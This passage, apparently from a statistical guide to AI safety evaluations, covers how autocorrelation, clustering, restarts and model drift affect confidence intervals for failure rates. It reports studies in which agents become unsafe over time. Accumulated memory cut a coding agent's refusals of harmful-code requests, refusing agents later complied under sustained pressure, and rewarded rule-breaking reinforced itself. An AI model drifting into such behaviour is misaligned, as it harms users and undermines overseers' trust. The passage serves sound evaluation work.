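Schessl's version always corrects too much, because $r_1r_2$ is smaller than $r_1$ when both are positive. For the running totals, it reduces 11,639 turn pairs to 435. The formula for correlations gives 868 if the label is as strongly autocorrelated as the metric, about 4,260 if the label's autocorrelation is 0.5, and the full 11,639 if it is zero. When every order of the labels is equally likely, the metric's autocorrelation has no effect, and the ordinary test's false-positive rate stays close to 5%. Schessl wrongly argues in an appendix that the rate would be about 70% even with random labels.

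*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) shows that corrections of this kind, including the better formula, fail when the true correlation is not zero. They can be used to test whether an association exists, but not to calculate a confidence interval for its strength.

The bootstrap half of Schessl's procedure doesn't depend on either formula, so some of the 34 failures would remain. But an association that fails a stricter test isn't necessarily spurious, since nine of the 30 weaker associations replicated, when chance alone would produce about one. The difference in replication rates is also weak evidence for this particular correction, because any stricter test selects stronger associations, which replicate more often. Autocorrelation also didn't predict which associations with the manipulation label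 would fail. All three rolling-window metrics survived with an average autocorrelation of 0.91, and both compression metrics failed with 0.11.

An evaluator who reports a failure rate would benefit most from knowing the autocorrelation of the manipulation label, because the label's average is the share of manipulative replies. Schessl gives autocorrelations only for the metrics. The labels came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which annotated up to 30 turns at a time, so part of any similarity between neighbouring labels could come from the annotator. A computational linguist reviewed a sample and found no systematic disagreement.

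### Differences between clusters

Autocorrelation within conversations also doesn't capture differences between conversations, which Schessl's data suggest are large. The label marked 29% of replies as manipulative in the 152 conversations and 9% in the 50 held back. If turns were independent, the standard error of that 20-point difference would be about 0.7 percentage points. So either replies in the same conversation are much alike, or the two sets differ in some other way, such as which of the five users they came from.

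Clustered standard errors cover both kinds of dependence. Suppose $n$ scores fall into $G$ clusters that don't influence one another, and write $Y_{gj}$ for score $j$ in cluster $g$. The variances of the cluster totals then add, and the squared total deviation of each cluster estimates its variance:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(\sum_{j}(Y_{gj}-\bar Y)\Big)^2}.$$

Multiplying out the inner square gives every product of two deviations from the same cluster, so the formula needs no assumption about how correlation changes with distance inside a cluster. It omits products from different clusters because their expected value is about zero. With a single cluster, the formula always gives zero, for the same reason that the sum of all sample autocovariances is zero.

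To see how much clustering matters, suppose each cluster has $m$ scores with variance $\gamma_0$, and any two scores in a cluster have correlation $c$. A cluster contains $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs, so the variance of its total is

$$m\gamma_0+m(m-1)c\,\gamma_0=m\gamma_0\,[1+(m-1)c].$$

Independent scores would give $m\gamma_0$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits to the survey statistician Kish (1965). $c$ is the intra-class correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters.

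Suppose a separate coin toss for each conversation sets its failure rate to either 2% or 8%, the two rates from the earlier example. Neighbouring turns then have essentially zero correlation around the conversation's own mean, so the lag-1 shortcut makes no correction. But $c$ is $0.0009/0.0475=0.019$, so with 100 turns per conversation the design effect is 2.9.

When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* recommends using their average size for $m$. This underestimates the design effect if a few clusters are much larger than the rest. For example, nine conversations of 20 turns and one of 320 have an average size of 50, which gives a design effect of 3.5 when $c=0.05$. For an average over all turns, the right size is $\sum m^2/\sum m$, which is 212 here and gives a design effect of 11.6. Schessl's conversations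 range from 11 to 507 turn pairs, with a median of about 36, so the choice of size matters for data like these.

### Prompts as clusters

Reusing prompts produced a large design effect in an audit of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, collected 8,830 responses from eight variants of Google's Gemini to 350 prompts, each under three sets of system instructions. A judge model scored sycophancy from 1 to 5. Scores for responses to the same prompt had an intra-class correlation of 0.171, which reflects the shared prompt rather than serial dependence. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect is 5.15, so the 8,830 responses estimate the average score about as precisely as 1,716 independent ones would. Keough concludes that the published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow.

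The factor of 2.3 is right for an average over all eight variants and all three sets of instructions, generalized to a larger population of similar prompts. It doesn't apply to one variant under one set of instructions, where each prompt has only one response apart from some re-runs, so $m$ is close to 1. It is also wrong for comparisons between variants, because they all answered the same prompts, and a prompt that provokes flattery from all of them cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* (2026) makes this point about a similar design. Its 2,400 responses held only as much information as 407 independent ones for the main outcome, but applying the design effect to comparisons between models would have widened intervals that clustering makes narrower. Keough compared the Gemini generations prompt by prompt and still found a clear difference.

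A design effect estimated for one statistic doesn't necessarily apply to another from the same data. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that 1,000 clustered rows carried as much information as 217 independent ones about the median and 621 about the 95th percentile. Keough would have needed a new estimate of the correlation within prompts to report the share of severely sycophantic responses instead of the average score.

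Clustering can also have little effect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined human preferences from Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Clustering by prompt changed the variance by at most 0.1%, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice.

Even a well-estimated effective sample size describes only the variance. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns against putting it into an exact binomial interval and recommends methods such as a beta-binomial model. In that model, each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Suppose $c=0.1$ and there are no failures in 100 clusters of ten rollouts. The design effect is 1.9, so the effective sample size is 526 and the $3/n$ rule gives an upper limit of 0.57%. The beta-binomial model gives 0.43%, and the limit would be 0.30% if the rollouts were independent.

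### When correlation decays inside a cluster

The design effect grows in proportion to cluster size if every pair of scores is equally correlated. In a long conversation, turns far apart may have little to do with each other. The exact design effect is then the finite-run factor from earlier, with $m$ in place of $n$:

$$1+2\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\Big(1-\frac km\Big)\rho_k .$$

This still equals $1+(m-1)c$ if $c$ is the average correlation over all pairs in the cluster, but that average now depends on conversation length. The table shows the effect of estimating $c$ from 20-turn conversations and using it for other lengths, when the true autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $0.6^k$.

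| Turns per conversation | True design effect | Average correlation between two turns | Design effect using $c=0.138$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.404 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 0.138 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.030 | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.003 | 139 |

Real conversations probably combine both patterns, with correlation that fades as turns get further apart and lasting differences between conversations. The clustered standard error accounts for both without estimating them separately.

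Resampling whole conversations also accounts for the correlation within them, because each conversation stays intact. It works like the moving-block bootstrap, with complete conversations as the blocks. Schessl drew 202 conversations with replacement and repeated this 2,000 times.

The evaluator must still decide whether to weight turns or conversations equally. Suppose half the conversations have 20 turns and a 2% failure rate, and the other half have 180 turns and a 10% failure rate. Weighting turns equally gives 9.2%, the chance that a randomly chosen reply is a failure. Weighting conversations equally gives 6%, the expected failure rate in a randomly chosen conversation.

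Both methods assume that clusters are independent. Schessl's 202 conversations came from five people, each with their own habits and topics. If the aim is to generalise to other users, each person is a cluster, so there are only five, and bootstrapping conversations can still give intervals that are too narrow.

### Independent restarts

An agent that keeps its memory through a whole evaluation produces one cluster. The evaluator can create more by restarting the agent, but each restart must reset everything that could carry information between runs: the model's context and any fine-tuned weights, the memory, the environment, and the tester. Kaur applies this to testers who choose each attack after seeing the last result, and counts a repetition as independent only if it starts with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. An expert who sends a hundred such probes has therefore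 completed one trial.

The runs also need fresh randomness. If the model always picks the most likely token and the tasks come in the same order, ten restarts can produce ten identical runs, with no spread in their scores. Using the same tasks in every run gives an interval for those tasks only, so whether to draw new ones depends on what the interval is meant to cover.

With $R$ runs of equal length, the evaluator treats each run's average $Z_r$ as one observation. If $\bar Z$ is the mean of these averages and $s$ is their standard deviation, the interval is

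$$\bar Z\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt R},$$

where $t$ has $R-1$ degrees of freedom. This is the batch-means formula, but the runs are independent by design, while batches from one run are only approximately so.

Ten runs of 100 rollouts might have 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 15 failures, which add up to 50 failures in 1,000 rollouts, as in the opening example. The standard deviation of the ten failure rates is 4.57 points, so the standard error is $4.57/\sqrt{10}=1.45$ points. With nine degrees of freedom, $t$ is 2.26, and the interval is 5% plus or minus 3.3 points, or 1.7% to 8.3%. Treating all the rollouts as independent would give plus or minus 1.35 points.

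Restarts can also reveal a lack of ergodicity, which no method based on one run can detect. In the coin-toss example with ten runs, some would average about 2% and others about 8%, and the mean across runs would estimate the overall 5%.

### What restarts cost

The interval covers the expected failure rate over the first 100 rollouts after a fresh start. In the original memory chain, that rate is 4.4%, compared with 5% in the long run. In the slower version from the last section, it is 2.3%. Most agents in such an evaluation never write the note, and about 61% of evaluations with ten runs would contain no rollout with the note.

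If users will reset the agent that often anyway, the shorter horizon is the right one. Otherwise the evaluator can drop the early part of each run. Dropping the first 50 of 100 rollouts brings the expected rate in the original chain to 4.9%, but discards half the data. In the slow chain, the runs would have to be many hundreds of rollouts long.

Dividing a fixed budget into fewer, longer runs reduces the effect of the starting state but raises the multiplier $t$, which is 2.78 with five runs and 12.7 with two. Using 1.96 instead makes the interval too short. In the ten-run example, the clustered formula above gives a standard error of 1.37 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives plus or minus 2.7 points instead of 3.3. If the run averages are normally distributed, that shorter interval has about 90% coverage. *GYROval* (2026) cites a guide by the economists Cameron and Miller to support its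 statements that clustered standard errors are biased downward when there are few clusters and that the usual minimum is about 50 clusters. It puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters.

The $t$ multiplier doesn't help if the run averages are far from normal. Suppose 10% of fresh runs go wrong early on and fail in 32% of rollouts, while the others fail in 2%. The expected rate is again 5%. But 35% of evaluations with ten runs include no bad run, and their intervals are typically about 2% plus or minus 1 point, which misses 5%. Coverage therefore can't be much above 65%. With 50 runs, only 0.5% of evaluations would include no bad run.

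If no run contains a failure, the interval again has zero width. The evaluator can instead treat each run as one trial that either contains a failure or doesn't. Ten clean runs then give a 95% upper limit of 26% on the probability that a fresh run contains any failure, since $0.74^{10}=0.05$. This limit holds for any dependence within a run, so it doesn't need the assumption about burst length that a single clean run requires. Lowering the limit to 3% takes about 100 clean runs.

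### Errors that every run shares

Clustering and restarts measure variation between clusters, so they can't detect an error that affects all of them equally. If the same judge model scores every run and inflates each run's failure rate by one percentage point, the spread between runs stays the same.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much such choices matter. Three judge models classified 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified every response eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperature settings, giving 50,760 judgements. Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for less than 5%. Intervals that ignored these sources had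 80% coverage, compared with 93% for intervals that included them.

Keough also found a substantial judge effect. When four judges scored the same 1,200 responses several times, a third of the variance in their votes was noise, and Keough attributes about half of that noise to differences between judges.

Messing argues that coverage gets worse as evaluators add items, because the variance from the choice of judge and instructions doesn't shrink. That is true of the variance from judges' overall leniency, but the largest component in the safety test came from disagreements about particular responses. These partly cancel over many responses, so Messing's formula divides this component by the number of items as well as the number of judges. Doubling the number of items gave the largest projected reduction in variance of any single change, 38.7%.

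Averaging over more judges reduces the error from any one judge's overall leniency. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings on the same 141 responses would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share, which an evaluator can find only by comparing their scores with an outside standard, such as careful human labels.

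## What goes wrong when the model changes during the evaluation?

The corrected interval assumes that the transition rule stays fixed throughout the evaluation. The rule might change if a provider updates the model halfway through without telling anyone, or if an agent starts behaving worse because of what it wrote in its own notes. There may then be no long-run failure rate to estimate, or the rate may be far from what users will experience next. The average and its error bar can look normal even when this happens.

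### A sudden change halfway through

Suppose the failure rate is 2% for the first 500 rollouts and 8% for the next 500, and the rollouts don't influence one another. A typical run has 10 failures in the first half and 40 in the second. The average is 5% and the usual 95% interval is 3.65% to 6.35%, which excludes both the old failure rate and the new one.

This interval is fine if the target is the average of the true failure rates over this particular run, which is 5%. Coverage is about right because the average variance of a score is 0.0466, slightly below the 0.0475 in the usual formula. But anyone who uses the new version needs its failure rate, which is 8%. The last 500 rollouts give an estimate of that rate with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

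Correcting for serial correlation makes things worse. Measured from the overall average, scores are 3 points too low in the first half and 3 points too high in the second. Two scores from the same half therefore contribute $0.03^2 = 0.0009$ to the sample autocovariance on average, and two from different halves contribute $-0.0009$. At lag $k$, up to 500, $1000-2k$ pairs lie within one half and $k$ pairs straddle the change, so the expected sample autocovariance is about

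$$0.0009\Big(1-\frac{3k}{1000}\Big).$$

It is still 0.0006 at lag 100, although no rollout affects any other. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, prove a general version. If the mean takes the values $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ during shares $r_1, r_2, \dots$ of a long run, every sample autocovariance at a fixed lag gains the same constant,

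$$d = \tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j} r_i r_j(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2 .$$

For two halves at 2% and 8%, this is $\tfrac12\times 2\times\tfrac14\times 0.06^2 = 0.0009$. A longer run with the same proportions has the same $d$. Because the constant doesn't shrink as the lag increases, the estimated long-run variance grows with the number of lags the evaluator includes. The table shows the average batch-means result for 1,000 rollouts, with the earlier memory chain for comparison.

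| Batch size | Variance factor, memory chain | Variance factor, shift | 95% half-width, shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 2.76 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.25 | 3.09 | 2.7 |
| 250 | 3.59 | 7.30 | 5.9 |

The memory chain's factor levels off while the shift's factor keeps rising, but estimates from a single run are too noisy to show the difference. With batches of 100, the two factors are almost the same. The interval includes both 2% and 8% only when the batches are so long that it also includes nearly every other value.

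Casini and colleagues recommend computing autocovariances inside short windows, each with its own average, and then averaging over the windows, so that a change in the model affects only the windows that contain it. But short windows also remove genuine slow correlation, such as the correlation caused by a note that stays in memory for hundreds of rollouts. The evaluator has to decide how slow a fluctuation can be before it counts as a change in the model.

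### Gradual drift and one-way changes

A gradual change is harder to detect because it adds less autocovariance. If the failure rate rises evenly from 2% to 8% over the run, the average is again 5%, but the added autocovariance is only $0.06^2/12 = 0.0003$, a third of that from the sudden change. We also can't tell from the average whether the rate will stop rising at 8%.

Some changes put the chain in an absorbing state, which it can never leave. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time, but after each rollout it has a 0.1% chance of permanently adopting a habit that raises its failure rate to 8%. Every agent eventually adopts the habit, so the long-run rate is 8%. But 37% of runs with 1,000 rollouts end before the agent adopts it. These runs look stationary and typically give 2% plus or minus 0.9 points. The central limit theorem holds for this chain, with averages centered on 8%, but 1,000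 rollouts are far too few for it to be useful.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted a chain to 357 runs by a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated workplace tasks. They gave each step one of five risk levels, based on the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. The highest level, a violation, was an absorbing state, so a run that reached it stayed there. The fitted model implies that every agent eventually commits a violation, but this is largely a result of that rule and of defining data exposure and tool use so that they can never go down. Only 2 of the 67 runs on code-debugging tasks contained a violation.

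The probability of a violation within a few steps is more informative, and it varied greatly between kinds of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all the tasks, the mild level looked more dangerous than the critical one (46% against 30%), because mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks. A statistical test also rejected the assumption that only the present risk level matters. Pooling may be part of the reason, because an agent's earlier levels are evidence of which kind of task it is doing.

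### A memory that reinforces itself

An agent can also become unpredictable under a rule that never changes. Suppose it starts with two examples in memory, one safe and one unsafe. In each rollout it copies an example chosen at random and stores the result as a new example. This is a Pólya urn, usually described with coloured balls. After $n$ rollouts with $S$ failures, the next one fails with probability

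$$\frac{S+1}{n+2}.$$

The first rollout fails with probability 1/2. The second fails with probability 2/3 if the first did and 1/3 if it didn't, which again averages 1/2. The probability of any sequence depends only on how many failures it contains, not on their order: a failure followed by a safe rollout has probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac13$, and so does the reverse. The scores are therefore stationary, and every pair has the same covariance as the first two,

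$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23-\tfrac14=\tfrac1{12}.$$

The variance of one score is 1/4, so the correlation is 1/3 at every lag, however long.

A single run shows none of this correlation. The share of failures in each run converges to a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. By de Finetti's theorem, the scores in a run with limit $\theta$ behave exactly like independent tosses of a coin that comes up "failure" with probability $\theta$. Their sample autocovariances are close to zero, so the estimators from earlier sections make almost no correction. If an agent's failure rate settles at 20%, the interval is about 20% plus or minus 2.5 percentage points.

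That interval is right for this agent's future failure rate, but not for other agents that start from the same two examples. The mean failure rate across those agents is 50%. After 1,000 rollouts, every number of failures from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, and only the 61 values from 470 to 530 give an interval that contains 50%, so coverage is 6%. With 10,000 rollouts, the interval is narrower and coverage drops to 2%.

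Chance events early in the run have most of the influence on an agent's final failure rate, because its memory is still small then. On average, the first 18 rollouts determine 90% of the variance in that rate.

The problem remains even with a safer starting memory. If the memory starts with 19 safe examples and 1 unsafe example, the expected failure rate is 5% and the correlation is only 1/21. But the middle 90% of agents settle at failure rates between 0.3% and 14.6%, and a confidence interval from one run of 1,000 rollouts contains 5% only about a fifth of the time.

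Forgetting old results makes the process ergodic, but the average may still converge too slowly to help. *Pólya Thresholds Graphs* (2026) studies urns in which each draw loses its effect after $M$ further steps. If our agent keeps its two original examples and only the latest 100 results, its average converges to 50%, but its variance factor is about 1,750, so 1,000 rollouts are worth less than one independent score.

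Real agents don't copy examples at random, although *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) notes that controlled studies of prompting use the same prediction rule. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a similar loop in which the agent remembers which actions earned rewards, and repeated success at breaking rules makes it more likely to break them again. Rewards push all agents in the same direction, so their failure rates would tend to rise together instead of spreading out as in the urn.

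### Central limit theorems for changing rules

Dobrushin proved in 1956 that the average can still be approximately normal when the transition rule changes from step to step. Sethuraman and Varadhan give a shorter proof in *A martingale proof of Dobrushin's theorem for non-homogeneous Markov chains*. They use the contraction coefficient $\delta$, which is the most that changing the present state can change the probability of any event at the next step. The quantity $\alpha = 1-\delta$ is larger when the next state depends less on the present one. In the earlier two-state example, a failure is 62% likely after a failure and 2% likely after a safe rollout, so $\delta = 0.62 - 0.02 = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.4$.

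Let $S_n$ be the total score and $\alpha_n$ the smallest $\alpha$ at any step of a run of length $n$. If the scores are bounded and their variances stay above some positive constant, then

$$\frac{S_n-E[S_n]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(S_n)}}$$

converges to a standard normal distribution, provided that $n^{1/3}\alpha_n$ grows without limit. The proof uses the martingale differences from before. Instead of one function $h$ for the whole run, it uses the excess failures expected over the remaining rollouts, computed with the rules that will apply to them.

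The normal distribution is centred on $E[S_n]$, the expected total for this schedule of rules and this starting state, which corresponds to an average failure rate of 5% in the shift example. The theorem doesn't provide a long-run failure rate, and the 5% would change if the developer made the switch at rollout 300 instead. The theorem also treats the variance of $S_n$ as known, but an evaluator has to estimate it, and a shift in the mean inflates the usual estimates.

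Li and Qin study an exception, in which the model changes on a repeating schedule and all its versions share an equilibrium. The long-run rate is then still the target, and the long-run variance is the sum of the autocovariances, each averaged over the positions in the cycle.

The power 1/3 is the best possible. Sethuraman and Varadhan present a counterexample by Bernstein and Dobrushin, a chain with two states that each have probability 1/2. The chain rarely switches at first and later switches almost every time, except that occasionally a fair coin toss chooses the next state regardless of the current one. With $\alpha_n = n^{-1/3}$ and 1,000 steps, the first phase lasts only about 10 steps but adds about as much to the variance of the total as the other 990, because the alternating scores in the later phase nearly cancel out. The total is the sum of a normal part and a non-normal part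 of similar size. An evaluation could have the same problem if one short phase of persistent failure accounted for much of the variance.

Dobrushin's condition is too strict for many agents. If an agent keeps a full transcript, two different transcripts can never lead to the same next state, so $\alpha_n = 0$. Even a single step that copies the state exactly makes $\alpha_n = 0$. *On conditions for Dobrushin's Central limit theorem for non-homogeneous Markov chains* (Veretennikov and Nurieva, 2025) allows some steps to mix very little if well-mixing steps make up at least a fixed share of every long stretch. If the well-mixing steps all have an $\alpha$ above some positive constant, the smallest $\alpha$ among the other steps can shrink as $n$ grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than $1/n$. For 1,000 rollouts, this lowers the benchmark for the smallest $\alpha$ from about 0.1 to about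 0.001, but a step with $\alpha = 0$ is still not allowed.

Lifšic's *On the central limit theorem for Markov chains* (1978), a separate paper from the 1978 note with Gordin, replaces the contraction coefficient with the maximal correlation $\beta_n$. This is the largest correlation between any function of one term and any function of the next, at any step of the run. The terms themselves must form a Markov chain and have mean zero, so each score is again measured from its own expected value. Unbounded scores must also satisfy a condition on extreme values. For bounded scores, the requirement reduces to $n^{1/3}(1-\beta_n)$ growing without limit, which has the same form as Dobrushin's condition.

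Lifšic's version is easier to satisfy. Veretennikov and Nurieva cite an inequality that implies $\beta \le \sqrt\delta$, so $1-\beta$ is at least half of $\alpha$. $1-\beta$ can also be much larger than $\alpha$, because $\delta$ depends on the worst pair of states even if the chain rarely visits them. But safety scores often don't form a Markov chain by themselves, as the memory chain showed, so Lifšic's theorem may not apply to them directly.

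### How much do real systems change?

The largest measured changes come from long conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests. A second copy of the same model played a persistent user, and a Llama Guard classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. For each model and request, they generated 2,500 conversations with 51 replies each, and examined every branch of conversations with six replies. Depending on the model and request, 85–100% of first replies were safe. This fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the last.

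The simulated user's messages often became less harmful as the replies became less safe, so Salmani and Lewis suggest that the models were responding to the accumulated history. They also caution that a message the classifier rates as safe may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. With only two requests, even thousands of conversations provide little evidence about other topics.

Safety can worsen and then partly recover during a conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models on 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they planned to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. The average over all turns is 47.5%, which is more than 5 percentage points from the rate on any single turn. Part of the second-turn increase may come from the questions rather than the models' memory of the conversation.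 Among conversations that began safely, the unsafe rate on the second turn ranged from 21.5% to 79.9% depending on the type of follow-up.

Models also differ greatly in how consistently they keep refusing. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that first refused a dangerous request later completed it under continued pressure. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. An evaluator therefore can't use one model's drift estimate for another.

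In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that accumulated memory made a coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. They let the agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of software tasks three times and write down strategies that had worked. With these notes, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights didn't change, so checking the model version would not have revealed the change in behavior.

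This experiment compares two snapshots, so it doesn't show how the change unfolded. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Ten questions can reveal a collapse but not a gradual decline, since even ten safe answers are compatible with a failure rate of 26%. *MemEvoBench* (2026) is a broader test that covers 36 types of risk in seven domains and uses a memory that mixes correct and misleading content.

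Training also changes the weights. Shao and colleagues measured the safety of two versions of Qwen2.5-7B every 10 steps during 200 steps of training on self-generated tasks, and found that it declined gradually. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model completed tasks safely in 72.9% of 48 attempts before training, 25.0% after training on the tasks alone, and 91.7% after training from the same starting point with an added penalty for violations. An average score pooled across such checkpoints would not describe any one of them.

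Some apparent changes between checkpoints are probably noise. *SafeBranch* (2026) reports that safety dipped at step 70 of one training run before peaking at step 90, but each score comes from only 32 tasks. If the success rate is near 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. The checkpoint with the best score also tends to be one that was lucky on those tasks.

Providers sometimes announce a new version. The newer GPT and Claude releases in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), for example, refused far less often than their predecessors. Unannounced changes are harder to account for. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression to lower numerical precision, a new system prompt and further reinforcement learning as changes a provider might make to a model without changing its interface.

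Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes in 189 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from ten providers. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They flagged a change when the day-to-day difference in these probabilities was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They flagged 37 changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, nearly all at endpoints serving open-weight models. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't answer.

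If changes occur evenly through the year, a month-long evaluation has about a 7% chance of including one. The chance is about 17% for Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate of changes. These figures don't measure how often safety changes, because the method also detects new hardware or software that doesn't affect the failure rate.

### Looking for a change

The simplest check compares early and late rollouts. In the shift example, the two halves differ by 6 points. The standard error of that difference is

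$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{500}+\frac{0.08\times0.92}{500}}\approx 0.0137,$$

so the difference is 4.4 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. If serial correlation multiplied the variance by 4, it would be only 2.2 standard errors.

Comparing the failure rates in the first and second halves of the evaluation works best if the model changes near the middle. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 8% at rollout 900 of 1,000, the second half averages 3.2%, and the halves differ by only 1.2 standard errors.

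A cumulative-sum test doesn't require a guess about the timing. The evaluator adds up the deviations from the overall average,

$$C_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(Y_i-\bar Y),$$

and finds the $k$ at which $C_k$ is furthest from zero. With a constant failure rate, $C_k$ wanders and returns to zero at the end. With a shift, it moves steadily away until the change and then steadily back. In the example it reaches $10-25=-15$ at rollout 500. Dividing by $\hat\sigma\sqrt n$, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated long-run variance, puts this on a standard scale. For independent rollouts,

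$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{0.0475\times1000}}\approx 2.18 .$$

If nothing has changed, the largest value exceeds 1.36 in only 5% of long runs, so the test detects the shift.

The test result depends on $\hat\sigma^2$, which the shift inflates. With the average variance factor from batches of 50, the statistic falls to 1.55, which is still significant. With batches of 100, it falls to 1.24, and the test fails to detect a fourfold increase in the failure rate. Casini and colleagues identify this loss of power as a main consequence of nonstationarity. Estimating the variance within short windows avoids most of this loss.

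The test also can't distinguish a changed model from a slow but stationary process. In the slow version of the memory chain, the agent fails 2% of the time without the note and 17% with it. If the note appears during the second half and stays for 200 rollouts, the two halves have expected failure rates of 2% and 8%, as in the shift example. If the process is stationary, the long-run rate is 5%, but if the change is permanent, the relevant rate is now 8%. Only further rollouts or a record of what changed in the system can show which case applies. Econometricians face the same ambiguity, which *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean* addresses.

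During continuous monitoring, the evaluator wants an alarm soon after a change but few false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alarm as the first time a running statistic exceeds a threshold. Page's rule from 1954 is the classic example. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 8%, the evaluator adds $\ln(0.08/0.02)=1.39$ for each failure, subtracts 0.063 for each safe rollout, and resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative. With independent rollouts and a threshold of 9.2, false alarms come at least 10,000 rollouts apart on average. After the change, the total rises by about 0.053 per rollout on average, so the alarm comes after roughly 175 rollouts, during which the model fails about 14 times.

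Bursts of failures make false alarms more frequent. Seven failures in a row are enough to cross the threshold. If the failure rate stays at 2% but each failure has a 62% chance of being followed by another, a burst that long occurs about every 2,300 rollouts. The paper therefore suggests testing for a change in the distribution of each score given the past, so that ordinary bursts don't count as a change.

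An evaluator can also monitor the model directly. In tests by Chauvin and colleagues, their tracking method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The method does not require the model to fail any safety tests, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint. It works only where the provider returns token probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter gateway did. A change in these probabilities is a reason to run the safety tests again.

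### Comparing several runs

With several restarted runs, evaluators can borrow a diagnostic from MCMC called $\hat R$ (R-hat), which compares the variation between runs with the variation within them. Let $W$ be the average variance of scores within a run of length $n$, and $V$ the variance of the run averages. Then

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}+\frac{V}{W}} .$$

If the starting points no longer affect the runs and all the runs are long enough, $\hat R$ is close to 1. Common cut-offs are 1.1 and, more recently, 1.01. For Pólya urn agents, $V$ is about 1/12 and $W$ about 1/6, so $\hat R$ is about 1.22, which exceeds both cut-offs and reveals the problem.

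When failures are rare, $\hat R$ is a poor way to detect that runs have different failure rates. In the coin-toss example, where each run has a failure rate of 2% or 8%, $V$ is about 0.0009 and $W$ is about 0.0466. $\hat R$ is then about 1.01 however long the runs are, because most of the total variance comes from chance within each rollout. The ratio $nV/W$ is much more sensitive. If rollouts are independent and all runs share one failure rate, it should be near 1, but in this example it is about 19 for runs of 1,000 rollouts. If scores within a run are correlated, the evaluator should compare the ratio with the variance factor instead of 1.

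The best-known improvement to $\hat R$ doesn't help either. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) show in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the traditional version can miss problems when values have heavy tails or when runs differ in their variance. The improved version, described in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022), replaces values with ranks and also compares distances from the median. But when all scores are 0 or 1 and most are 0, neither step changes $\hat R$.

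With many short runs, $\hat R$ can have the opposite problem and never signal convergence. *Nested $\hat R$* (2021) shows that this happens because the runs' averages differ by chance, even when the runs no longer depend on their starting points. In the two-state example with runs of 20 rollouts, $\hat R$ is about 1.08 although every run starts in equilibrium. The paper solves this by grouping runs that share a starting point and comparing the groups.

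If the runs disagree, it helps to know which ones are similar. *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) computes $\hat R$ for every pair of runs and links the pairs that agree, so each connected group corresponds to one region of behaviour. An evaluator could then read the transcripts from each group to see how agents that settled at 2% differ from those that settled at 8%. For rare failures, though, $nV/W$ would be a better measure of agreement than $\hat R$.

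### Behaviour that no run has reached

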